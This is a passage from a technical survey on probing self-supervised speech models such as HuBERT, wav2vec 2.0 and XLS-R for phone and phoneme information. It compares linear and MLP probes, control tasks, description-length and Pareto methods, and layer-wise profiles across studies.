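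Both sides are partly right. The probe has to learn which random tag goes with each word, because no model has seen those pairings, but the activation determines how easily the probe can recognise the word. Selectivity is therefore sound for comparing two probes on the same activations, since both have the same access to word identity, but much less reliable for comparing layers or models. Hewitt and Liang's linear part-of-speech probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, with selectivities of 26.0 and 31.4. They suggest that probes rely less on word identity in the second layer, but say that this only reopens the question of which layer represents parts of speech better. In a speech model, a word-based control task would be easier in layers where words are easier to recognise, even with an identical probe.

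Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for always using the best-scoring probe, proposed changing the activation instead of the labels. Their control function c turns the activation h into something less informative, and the gain is the information lost:

gain = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h))

For text, c can keep only the word's identity, so the gain measures the information that context adds. For phones, c could replace each activation with the index of its nearest k-means cluster, and the gain would measure the phonetic information lost in that replacement.

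Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe. They measure both by cross-entropy. Below, H is cross-entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's.

H(control task) − H(real task) = I(Y; h) + KL(control task) − KL(real task) + constant

H(from c(h)) − H(from h) = gain + KL(from c(h)) − KL(from h)

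The two lines have the same form. If the control divergences don't depend on the probe, both criteria rank probes by their divergence on the real task.

The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that random labels are independent of the activation, so that the probe can do no better than ignore the activation. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the labels depend on the word, which can be identified from the activation. Their linear probe got 71.2% of the labels right and their MLP 92.8%, so the control divergence varies a great deal with the probe, and the task is meant to measure that variation. The argument holds for labels drawn separately for each example, but such labels can't be used to detect memorisation on test data.

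The experiments also leave open whether the two criteria are equivalent. Across their settings, Zhu and Rudzicz found rank correlations between the criteria of 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. They regard this as high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But all of these correlations are weak, which suggests that the choices of criterion and score both matter. Their general recommendation, to use some control rather than rely on the real score alone, doesn't depend on the criteria being equivalent.

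### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number, the description length. A sender has the activations and the phone labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. A good probe shortens the message by predicting the labels, but the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the description length must also include the bits needed to convey it.

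The variational code counts that cost directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

α is a distribution over probe weights that the sender and receiver agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first part is the length of the code needed to send the probe, and the second is the length needed to send the labels once the receiver has the probe.

The online code avoids sending any weights. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue:

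L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

Suppose a researcher has 8,000 labelled phones from 38 classes. The first 1,000 cost 5.25 bits each. The cross-entropies in this example are invented.

| Block | Phones | Linear, bits per phone | Linear, total | MLP, bits per phone | MLP, total |
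|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 5,250 | 5.25 | 5,250 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 2.6 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 2,800 | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 4,000 | 0.9 | 3,600 |
| All | 8,000 | | 14,050 | | 14,450 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 42,000 bits. The MLP makes better predictions by the end, but its code is 400 bits longer because it needed more examples to learn. This result depends on the size of the corpus. If the MLP kept its advantage of 0.1 bits per phone, it would make up the difference after another 4,000 phones. A description length is therefore meaningful only together with the number of examples, and comparisons must use the same data, divided into the same blocks.

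In speech, each new block should also contain new speakers, because leaks between blocks make the code too short.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment using an MLP with two hidden layers. ELMo's layer 0 contains word vectors computed without context.

| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy, % | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real tags | 93.7 | 173 |
| 0 | Random tags | 96.3 | 302 |
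| 1 | Real tags | 97.5 | 96 |
| 1 | Random tags | 91.9 | 515 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because the word alone determines a random tag, whereas a real tag can depend on the sentence. The description length was still much longer for the random tags. At that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also ranked layers 1 and 2 in the same order with every random seed, whereas accuracy did not.

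The variational code produced similar lengths and removed unnecessary units during training. At layer 1, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer kept 55 and 35 units in its last two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. This supports the idea that the real tags can be predicted with a simpler probe.

Voita and Titov conclude that researchers who measure description length don't need to search for probe settings. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that the result depends on α, and that a researcher could choose an α that makes a favoured probe look simple. The online code has no α, but it depends on the learning rate, initial weights and block sizes. These settings affect the choice between a linear probe and an MLP most in the early blocks, where a badly trained MLP adds many bits to the description length.

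### Accuracy as a curve

Pimentel and colleagues propose reporting many probes instead of one. They plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keep the Pareto-optimal probes, those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. To summarise a representation in one number, they use the hypervolume, which is the area under this curve up to a fixed maximum complexity, but they advise showing the curve as well.

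For linear probes, they measured complexity by the rank or by the nuclear norm:

‖W‖\* = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

The singular values σ are the factors by which W stretches the activation space along its main directions. Training minimises

−Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖\*

and a larger λ gives a simpler probe. Doubling every activation halves the weights needed for the same predictions, so nuclear norms from two layers are comparable only after the same scaling.

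These measures don't cover MLPs, so Pimentel and colleagues measured an MLP's complexity by how well it could memorise. They shuffled the labels across individual training examples, retrained the probe, and measured its accuracy on those same examples. Unlike a control task, this method doesn't rely on repeated words or test data, so it measures the probe's raw capacity.

Simple probes predicted part-of-speech tags about as well as complex ones, and in English, giving each word its usual tag was right 86% of the time. Pimentel and colleagues therefore call for harder tasks. When they probed for the full grammatical tree of an English sentence, more complex probes were more accurate, and the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, which ignores context. Phone probes need a reference curve like fastText's, made by probing a spectrogram.

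The next table uses invented scores to show how a curve might look for one speech layer. The control task uses three-phone sequences and has a phone-only baseline of 30%.

| Probe | Parameters | Real phones, % | Control labels, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 8,098 | 80.5 | 33 |
| MLP, 10 units | 8,108 | 80.0 | 37 |
| Linear, full rank | 29,222 | 84.0 | 38 |
| MLP, 50 units | 40,388 | 86.2 | 41 |
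| MLP, 256 units | 206,630 | 86.5 | 63 |

If the control score measures complexity, the 10-unit MLP is not on the frontier, because the rank-10 linear probe is more accurate and memorises less. The 256-unit MLP is on the frontier, but it scores only 0.3 points higher on real phones than the 50-unit MLP and memorises far more.

### A rule for choosing the size

A researcher can train linear probes at several ranks, such as 5, 10, 20 and full rank, and MLPs with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 256 hidden units, each with a few weight penalties. For each kind of probe, the researcher finds the best score on the validation speakers and keeps the smallest probe within half a point of it. If scores vary by more than half a point between seeds, that variation is a better margin. For the scores in the table, this rule selects the full-rank linear probe and the 50-unit MLP.

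Choosing the probe with the highest selectivity would be a mistake, because a limit that lowers the score by 5 points on real phones and 6 on the control labels raises selectivity but makes the probe miss phonetic information. Control scores are more useful after the probe sizes are chosen, for interpreting the gap between the linear probe and the MLP. In the table, the chosen MLP scores 2.2 points higher than the linear probe on real phones and only 3 points higher on the control labels, so memorised sequences are unlikely to explain the gap. They would be a likely explanation if the MLP had led only at 256 units, where the control score jumps to 63%.

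This rule is for studying how a layer encodes phones. Someone who only wants to know whether the information is present should use the best-scoring probe, and there may be reasons to prefer larger probes for a benchmark. When labelled speech is scarce, the online code also helps because it shows which probe learns from fewer examples.

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control-task baselines, using the least expressive probe that the question allows, and checking results across seeds and data splits. For a phone probe, a complete report gives the following for both the linear probe and the MLP:

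- the rank or hidden size, the weight penalty and the range of values tried
- accuracy or macro-F1 on real phones, and the cross-entropy in bits
- the control score, the unit that received random labels, and the phone-only baseline
- the scores of the larger and smaller probes, as a curve or a table
- the number of training speakers and labelled phones, and the variation across seeds and random tables

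## Comparing layers and models with a probe

Researchers often train the same kind of probe on every layer of a model and plot the scores by layer. This curve, the layer profile, is the usual evidence for claims about where a model encodes phones. Switching from a linear probe to an MLP reverses the order of two layers only if it raises the lower-scoring layer's score by enough to overtake the other's. For example, if layer 6 beats layer 10 by 3 points with a linear probe, the order reverses only if the switch raises layer 10's score by over 3 points more than it raises layer 6's.

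The same condition applies when comparing models. S-JEPA trailed WavLM by 3.3 points with the linear probe but overtook it with the MLP because its probe gap was 3.8 points larger.

### HuBERT's profile with both probes

In a November 2026 study, Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch, saved copies during training, and probed all 12 Transformer layers of each copy. With both linear and MLP probes, HuBERT's best layer for phonemes was layer 5 at 250,000 updates and layer 9 at 650,000.

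The update counts are cumulative across two separate models. HuBERT's second round of training starts again from random weights, with new cluster labels. The first round lasted 250,000 updates and the second 400,000. The second-round model's best layer was already layer 9 after 250,000 updates of its own, so longer training doesn't explain the move from layer 5.

The top of the network changed most between the rounds. The table gives the mean macro-F1 over layers 10 to 12.

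| Probe | End of first round | End of second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.56 | 0.72 | +0.16 |
| MLP | 0.61 | 0.74 | +0.13 |
| Probe gap | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |

The probe gap shrinks by more than half, but the scores are given to two decimals, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05. As a share of the distance between the linear score and a perfect F1, the gap shrinks less, from 11% to 7%.

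The MLP score also rose by 0.13, so most of the improvement in the linear score involves phonetic information that a 256-unit MLP couldn't extract from the first-round model's top layers either. Only the remaining 0.03 looks like information that was already there in a nonlinear form and became more linear in the second round. If that explained the whole improvement, the MLP score would have stayed about the same.

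With both probes, the scores of layers 1 to 3 barely changed between training rounds. In wav2vec 2.0, which has only one round of training, the best layer settled at 7 or 8 after about 20,000 updates. At the end of training, wav2vec 2.0's macro-F1 was 0.83 at layer 8 and 0.69 at layer 12. HuBERT's final scores varied less across layers, at about 0.75 in layers 7 to 10 and 0.72 in the last two.

Tanibata and colleagues trained each speech model only once, and at 250,000 updates HuBERT's best layer beat the next best by less than 0.002. With another training run, layer 4 or 6 could easily come out best, so they base their conclusions on groups of layers.

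Other methods support the broader pattern. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) compared standard HuBERT with a version trained on wav2vec 2.0's contrastive task, over two rounds of training. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the activations that correlate as strongly as possible with the phoneme labels. After one round, the correlation dropped sharply above layer 9 whichever task the model had learned, but after two rounds it didn't. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both rounds combined still showed the drop, which suggests that the new cluster labels in the second round prevented it in HuBERT.

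The pattern also appeared in Dutch. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and both rounds of HuBERT with two random seeds each. They projected the activations onto the directions that best separate phones and measured how tightly each phone clustered there. Only the second-round HuBERT models kept high phone scores in their last layers. However, all the test recordings came from one man. This method and canonical correlation are also both linear, so the MLP scores are the main evidence that HuBERT's top layers gained phonetic information rather than just a more linear arrangement of it.

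### Words and phonemes in XLS-R

Choi and colleagues found profiles that do depend on the probe. They studied a 24-layer, 300-million-parameter version of XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. The recordings covered six languages, with 76 words and 99 phonemes as labels. They cut out the audio for each word or phoneme, passed it through the model on its own, and averaged the activations over time.

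For words, the linear probe's estimate of mutual information peaked in the middle layers. Fine-tuning gave higher estimates at every layer, with no such peak. Estimates from an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units fell between those from the linear probe and fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues conclude that the later layers retain word information in a nonlinear form, so the linear probe underestimates it.

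The MLP results are better evidence for this than the fine-tuning results, because the fine-tuning probe includes all the layers above the one it reads and so gets smaller with depth. The layer-6 probe can do anything the layer-7 probe can, by leaving layer 7 unchanged. The fine-tuning curve therefore can't rise with depth unless training goes wrong, however the model encodes words. It also falls steeply near the top, where little of the network is left to fine-tune. The MLP is the same size at every layer, but Choi and colleagues ran it at only five layers and only for words.

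The ranking of the methods also depended on the score. In the early layers, fine-tuning had slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe but a higher information estimate.

For phonemes, the linear probe's curve had no peak in the middle layers and didn't fall in the later ones. Choi and colleagues suspect this is because the phoneme task is easier than the word task. When they made the word task easier by keeping only words with more examples, the peak gradually disappeared. But they describe the resulting word curve as never rising with depth, and the phoneme curve as never falling. An easier task may explain the missing peak, but not why phonemes remain so easy to decode near the top of XLS-R.

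### Why the phoneme profiles disagree

With linear probes, HuBERT's phoneme profile has a peak and XLS-R's doesn't. The two studies differ in at least three ways that could matter.

| | HuBERT study | XLS-R study | Effect on the phoneme profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 layers, English | 24 layers, multilingual | Partly tested, on other models |
| Audio input | Whole utterance | Clip of one phoneme | Untested |
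| Activations | Single frames | Average over the clip | Untested |

There is some evidence that the layers richest in phonetic information differ between models. *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* applied one method to two sizes of wav2vec 2.0. In the 12-layer version, phone information peaked around layers 6 and 7. In the 24-layer version, it was equally high around layer 11 and layers 18 to 19, and dipped in between. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) compared how well four 24-layer models, including XLS-R and HuBERT, found the boundaries between phones. The final layer of WavLM did best. Large models therefore don't always follow the profile of smaller ones. But XLS-R is trained in the same way as wav2vec 2.0, whose 12-layer version loses phonetic information in its top layers, so the training method is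 no reason to expect the peak to disappear in XLS-R.

Cutting the audio can also change the activations considerably. *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* (2024) compared words using activations from the large version of HuBERT, giving the model either whole utterances or only the clip of each word. All pairs of words looked about equally similar with whole utterances, but the differences between pairs were much larger with clips. This experiment measured similarities between words and didn't use a phone probe.

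The peak may be missing because a clip has no neighbouring phones. In a whole utterance, the later layers mix in features of the sounds before and after, which may make the current phone harder to identify with a linear probe. Averaging could also have an effect, since it reduces noise in individual frames but removes the order of events within a phone.

A direct test would be to run HuBERT and XLS-R on the same recordings, using both kinds of input, and to probe both single frames and averages. This would give eight linear profiles with the same phone labels. Adding an MLP probe would show whether any drop in accuracy in the top layers occurs because phonetic information is lost or because it becomes harder to decode linearly.

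### When the probe changes the ranking of models

Changing the probe can change the ranking of models without changing the ranking of layers within each model. In *Audio ALBERT*, Chi, Chung and colleagues (2020) compared two six-layer models that learn to reconstruct masked stretches of a spectrogram. Mockingjay has separate weights for each layer, while Audio ALBERT uses the same weights in all six. They probed every layer for 72 phonemes with a linear probe and with MLPs of one and two hidden layers. With all three probes, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers of each model. But Mockingjay scored higher than Audio ALBERT with shallower probes and lower with deeper ones.

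Zaiem and colleagues tested this problem on a larger scale, with nine models and seven tasks. For each task, they first used the classifier from the popular benchmark SUPERB, or a similar classifier, and then replaced it with one of a different design. Each classifier's input was a weighted sum of all the model's layers, with the weights learned during training. The table gives the classifiers' sizes for the smaller speech models and the correlation between the two classifiers' rankings of the models, where 1 means the same order.

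| Task | Parameters, first classifier | Parameters, second classifier | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing LibriSpeech | 39.9 million | 11.2 million | 0.97 |
| Transcribing spontaneous English | 39.9 million | 32.4 million | 0.56 |
| Transcribing Welsh | 40.3 million | 1.9 million | 0.62 |
| Transcribing Basque | 40.3 million | 1.9 million | 0.15 |
| Verifying speakers | 7.0 million | 9.2 million | 0.75 |
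| Recognising emotions | 13,800 | 7.3 million | 0.34 |
| Classifying requests to a home assistant | 3,100 | 42 million | 0.66 |

With only nine models, two unrelated rankings typically give a correlation of about 0.35, positive or negative, so the results for Basque and emotions are no better than chance. On Basque, the large version of wav2vec 2.0 had the lowest word error rate with the first classifier and the highest with the second.

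These tasks do not include phone classification. On transcription, the closest task, the rankings were almost identical for LibriSpeech but not for the other three corpora. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased towards LibriSpeech, which is a standard benchmark and part of the models' training data. If so, a ranking of phone probes might also look more stable on LibriSpeech than on other recordings.

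They recommend larger classifiers for benchmarks. On most tasks these gave better results, including on recordings from other corpora, and narrowed the gap between small and large speech models. For requests to a home assistant, the mean difference between the large and small versions of a model fell from 14.2 points to 3.3. Someone building a product can attach any classifier that fits the budget, so a benchmark that uses a weak one may rank the wrong models highest.

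Interpretability researchers, by contrast, want to learn what the speech model has computed. A large classifier can make this harder to determine because it can compute much of the information itself. The second speaker-verification classifier had an error rate of 3.4% on plain spectrograms, lower than on two of the nine speech models. Its score on a speech model is therefore weak evidence of whether that model had already separated the speakers.

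The learned layer weights are also poor evidence of which layers hold the information. For emotion recognition with HuBERT and WavLM, the linear classifier put almost all its weight on the last layer, while the larger classifier drew on many layers. Zaiem and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on four models using the layer weights that the larger classifier had learned. Accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, so the linear classifier could use other layers about equally well.

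### Looking for traces of a first language

A layer profile can also reveal differences between models with different training histories. In *Lost but not erased*, published in August 2026, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, using English, French and German. They wanted to know whether any trace of the first language remained, as it seems to in people adopted from abroad as young children.

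One group of models learned German and then French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, their recognition of German had fallen almost to the level of a decoder that receives no useful audio. The researchers then trained linear probes for 51 phonemes on each of the 12 encoder layers and tested them on German. They compared the results with those from models that had learned only French and models that had learned English before French.

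In all groups, phoneme accuracy was highest in layers 5 to 8. But the advantage of early German over French alone was largest in layers 1 to 4 and was not significant in layers 9 to 12. Probing only the layer with the highest phoneme accuracy would therefore have underestimated the trace of the first language.

The models that started with English also did better on German than the French-only models in layers 1 to 4, so part of the advantage comes from training on a related language. Early exposure to the tested language itself added to that advantage. Across all six combinations of first and second language, models with that exposure did better than the controls in both layers 1 to 4 and layers 5 to 8.

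Plantinga and colleagues found no advantage in layers 9 to 12, but they used only linear probes, so those layers may still have contained traces of German in a nonlinear form that an MLP might detect. They also compared models by which recordings had similar activations and again found almost no trace above layer 4, but this method could also miss a small nonlinear difference.

Another weakness is that they excluded 5 of 93 models because the probe's accuracy at the middle layer was below 50%. They had trained each probe for only 300 updates. Training the five models' probes for longer would have shown whether the low scores came from the probes or from the speech models.

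Retraining gave stronger evidence for the role of the early layers. Models exposed to German early in training relearned it in 14% fewer updates than French-only models needed to learn it. When the researchers exchanged layers between the two groups, swapping layers 1 to 4 reduced this advantage the most.

### Making a claim about layers

A claim about where a probe peaks should usually name a range of layers. *InsideSSL* reports that linear phoneme probes peaked at layers 7 and 8 of the published HuBERT model, compared with layer 9 for the copy that Tanibata and colleagues trained. The recordings and labels also differed, so a shift of one or two layers isn't surprising. The same paper puts the peak of data2vec, another 12-layer model, at layer 4, which is a much clearer difference.

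Flat profiles can produce even larger disagreements. *Which Layer to Trust?* (2026) used XLS-R to detect artificial singing voices. In noisy recordings, the best layer was 7 with one random seed and 15 with another, and the layers in between scored almost equally. Either seed alone would suggest a precise location, but a fair summary of the result is "layers 7 to 15".

To find the range of layers that could be the best, researchers can resample the test speakers and list every layer whose score is not clearly below the highest. Resampling accounts only for variation from the choice of speakers, so a claim about HuBERT in general also requires testing several independently trained copies. If the claim includes the best layer's score, they should choose that layer on validation speakers and report its score on test speakers, because the highest of 12 noisy scores is likely to be too high if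 the same speakers are used for both.

Both probes should run at every layer, with the same size and the same range of settings throughout. The results then determine the wording:

- If the linear score falls and the MLP score doesn't, the phones have become harder to read linearly.
- If both fall, single frames have probably lost phonetic information, although a stronger probe or neighbouring frames might still recover it.
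- If only a linear probe was run, the claim should be about where phones are most linearly readable.

The claim should also identify the exact version of the model, including any fine-tuning. *[b] = [d]* (2026) examined two phone recognisers fine-tuned from the same multilingual model. Fine-tuning strengthened the phonological structure mainly in the deeper layers of one and in the earlier layers of the other.

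A well-stated claim about HuBERT might read: "In one trained copy of HuBERT Base, tested on single frames from whole TIMIT sentences, an MLP probe scored highest in layers 7 to 10, and a linear probe had the same best layer."

Comparisons between models should also use whole profiles, or at least each model's best layer. Ioannides and colleagues compared only the final layers of S-JEPA, HuBERT and WavLM. The linear profiles in *InsideSSL* peak well before the final layer in both HuBERT and WavLM. In the HuBERT model that Tanibata and colleagues trained, the MLP's macro-F1 was about 0.03 lower in the last two layers than at the peak. S-JEPA's half-point lead over WavLM with the MLP could therefore disappear if each model's best layer were compared, unless S-JEPA also peaks before its last layer.

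## What linear separability shows about how phones are arranged

A high linear score shows that hyperplanes can divide a layer's activations into phones with few errors. This does not imply an orderly arrangement, such as one where a single direction distinguishes every voiced consonant from its voiceless partner, because hyperplanes can also separate phones in a disorderly arrangement. With few enough frames, they can even separate randomly assigned labels.

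### Separating random labels

Suppose a researcher labels p frames as [p] or [b] by tossing a coin for each. There are 2ᵖ possible labellings. In N dimensions, the number that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

C(p, N) = 2 × Σ (p − 1 choose i), with i running from 0 to N − 1

Thomas Cover published this result in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the existing points can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise it remains one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point costs it one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is C(p, N − 1):

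C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

The points must be in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

A linear probe's constant counts as one more dimension, because it acts as the weight of an extra coordinate that always equals 1. For four points in a plane, N is therefore 3, and the formula gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions make one pair of opposite corners red and the other pair blue, as in the earlier example.

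For a layer with 768 coordinates, N is 769.

| Frames with random labels | Share of labellings that a hyperplane can separate |
|---|---|
| 769 or fewer | 100% |
| 1,450 | 99% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | Less than 0.01% |

A linear probe with N adjustable weights can separate exactly half of the possible two-class labelings of 2N frames in general position. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes this as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

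Cover also asked whether separating the training points determines the label of a new one. The new point is ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it on one side and some on the other. If all separable labellings are equally likely, his formula gives the probability of ambiguity as C(p, N − 1) / C(p, N). With 1,538 frames the probability is 96%, so separating them perfectly rarely determines the label of the next frame. With five times as many frames it is still 11%.

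Cover points out that this analysis leaves out the tendency of real categories to form clusters. Frames of [p] resemble each other, so a phone probe can do well on new speakers. A probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss gets about half of new frames right, however well it separated its training frames, so only held-out accuracy distinguishes the two probes.

### A margin that depends on the size of the weights

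A wide gap between clusters seems to be better evidence of organisation than a narrow one. Choi and colleagues treat linear probing as a way of estimating mutual information, and they propose the margin as a definition of how good a representation is. Their theorem covers two equally common classes. If w·h + b is above 0 for every frame of the first class and below −d for every frame of the second, the linear probe's estimate of the mutual information differs from the true value by less than e⁻ᵈ nats.

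For estimates from cross-entropy, the proof takes a few lines. Let the probe score the first class as w·h + b and the second as −(w·h + b) − d. On every frame, the correct score is then above 0 and the wrong one below −d, so the correct score leads by more than d. The loss on each frame is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), which is less than e⁻ᵈ. Since the classes are separable, the true mutual information is the whole entropy of the label, and the estimate falls short of it by the average loss. (The published proof uses a different estimator, and one step applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, but the bound does hold for cross-entropy.)

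The theorem's weakness is that d measures a difference in scores, not a distance between activations. Multiplying w and b by 10 makes d ten times larger without moving the boundary. If the empty strip between the two classes has width g, then d = ‖w‖g, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A strip 0.01 wide gives d = 1 and a bound of 0.37 when ‖w‖ is 100, but d = 10 and a bound of 0.00005 when ‖w‖ is 1,000. Without a limit on ‖w‖, a narrow strip can give as small a bound as a wide one, and the theorem applies equally to random labels that happen to be separable.

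A limit on ‖w‖ makes the margin informative. If ‖w‖ is at most 10, the narrow strip gives a bound of 0.90, which is useless because it exceeds one bit (0.69 in these units), while a strip of width 1 gives 0.00005. Two layers can be compared this way only if the researcher scales their activations identically and uses the same limit. Real phones also overlap, so they usually have no margin. Held-out cross-entropy under a fixed limit on the weights is then a practical substitute, because it is lower when classes are far apart and still allows some errors.

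### Phones and phonemes in HuBERT

Even a wide margin doesn't show which categories a model has formed. To study this, Martin and colleagues used separate probes for phone labels, which group the *p* in *speak* with the *b* in *beak*, and phoneme labels, which group it with the *p* in *peak*. The recordings contained 26,793 real words and 9,592 invented ones, each spoken in isolation, and the researchers averaged the results over plosives made at the lips, behind the teeth and at the back of the mouth.

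Both probes score near the maximum on HuBERT's Transformer layers, but this is weaker evidence for phonemes than it seems. A straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. If a layer keeps the plosives of *peak*, *speak* and *beak* apart in any way, a linear probe will probably succeed with both sets of labels. The scores therefore show that HuBERT distinguishes three kinds of plosive, but not that it groups two of them together.

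Comparing the two groupings is more informative when the probe has few dimensions to work with. On the 16 principal components that Martin and colleagues kept, phoneme labels were easier to predict than phone labels in HuBERT's last convolutional layers and first Transformer layers. Phone labels did relatively better in later layers. We would expect phoneme labels to have an advantage if the plosive in *speak* were closer to the one in *peak* than to the one in *beak*.

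However, phoneme labels were also easier in the untrained HuBERT and in the version trained on sounds other than speech. Neither can have learned English phonemes, so something in the recordings must make that grouping easier. Martin and colleagues suggest that their one speaker may have pronounced the initial /b/ with a different voice onset time from the plosive in *speak*, which would make the class without a puff of air a mixture of two sounds. Pitch could also explain the result, because a 2015 study they cite describes pitch at the onset of voicing as a secondary cue that varies with the phoneme, not the voice onset time.

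Speech-trained HuBERT's lead over both other versions is more convincing, because it shows that training on speech made these distinctions more prominent among the main directions of the activations. The Transformer wasn't necessary for these distinctions, since scores using all dimensions were already high within the first few convolutional layers.

### Directions for phones, tones and speakers

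In *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) studied whether different kinds of information have their own directions in four 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 models, trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. They tested each model on all four languages and on Thai. Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai are tone languages, in which a syllable's pitch pattern distinguishes words.

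Their method has three steps:

1. Average the activations of each phone, which gives one 768-dimensional vector per phone. Do the same for each of 40 speakers and each tone.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the phone averages. The resulting directions span the phone subspace. The speaker and tone averages give two more subspaces.
3. Remove the directions of one subspace from another and measure the share of variance that remains. A value of 1 means that the subspaces are orthogonal, so removing one doesn't affect the other.

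Phones and speakers were close to orthogonal in nearly all layers, whatever the training and test languages. Tones were also largely orthogonal to both, though slightly less so.

Values near 1 arise partly because the space has many dimensions. Gubian and colleagues used 35 directions each for phones and speakers. Removing 35 random directions from a 768-dimensional space removes only 4.6% of the variance on average, so two unrelated subspaces would also look nearly orthogonal. An untrained network is a stricter baseline because it takes the same recordings as input. Training clearly made phones and tones more orthogonal to each other than in this baseline, but it made less difference for tones and speakers.

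Gubian and colleagues attribute the pattern to statistical independence. Any speaker can produce any phone, so a model can describe speakers and phones separately. Tones and phones are less independent, because some syllables allow only certain tones. They measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1. For consonants at the end of a syllable, it was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai, and the languages ranked in the same order for initial consonants and for vowels. As predicted, tones and phones were most orthogonal in Mandarin and least in Thai.

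With three languages, two unrelated orders would match one time in six. Averaging alone could also produce this result. If a final [k] occurs mostly with one tone, the average activation for [k] includes whatever the model encodes about that tone, and the subspaces overlap even if the model encodes tone and phone separately in every frame. This would also explain why the language of the test recordings mattered more than the training language. Giving each phone the same mixture of tones before averaging would help show whether the averaging causes the overlap.

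Orthogonal subspaces help a phone probe work on new speakers, because a new speaker's voice shifts the activations mostly along directions the probe doesn't need. But the method compares only averages, and an MLP can recover a speaker's identity from CPC activations even after the speakers' averages have become equal.

### Adding and scaling a voicing direction

Suppose a layer gives each of four phones its own coordinate, so that [b] is at (1, 0, 0, 0), [p] at (0, 1, 0, 0), [d] at (0, 0, 1, 0) and [t] at (0, 0, 0, 1). A linear probe can separate any grouping of these phones with wide margins. For example, the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) classify voicing perfectly. But the layer has no general voicing direction, because the step from [p] to [b], (1, −1, 0, 0), is at a right angle to the step from [t] to [d], (0, 0, 1, −1). A voicing probe trained only on [b] and [p] would be at chance on [d] and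 [t].

If the layer instead had one coordinate for voicing and another for place, the step from [t] to [d] would be the same vector as the step from [p] to [b], so [p] + [d] − [t] would equal [b]. Ordinary probe scores can't distinguish these arrangements, because both allow perfect separation. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested for the second arrangement in recordings of 96 languages, using the 24-layer versions of WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, all trained only on English.

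They took phonological features from PanPhon, a database that lists properties such as voicing and lip rounding for each phone, and looked for every set of four phones whose features form an analogy like the one above. They found 236 sets in TIMIT and 468 in a corpus of 95 other languages. For each set, they measured a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors), for example between [b] and [p] + [d] − [t]. The analogy succeeded if this similarity was clearly higher than the similarity between [b] and a random other phone, and clearly lower than the similarity between two recordings of [b].

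| Input | English, % of analogies that succeed | 95 other languages, % |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM, best layer | 92 | 93 |
| HuBERT, best layer | 94 | 45 |
| wav2vec 2.0, best layer | 61 | 39 |
| MFCCs from the whole utterance | 19 | 19 |
| MFCCs from a clip of each phone | 67 | 50 |
| Spectrogram from the whole utterance | 0 | 0 |

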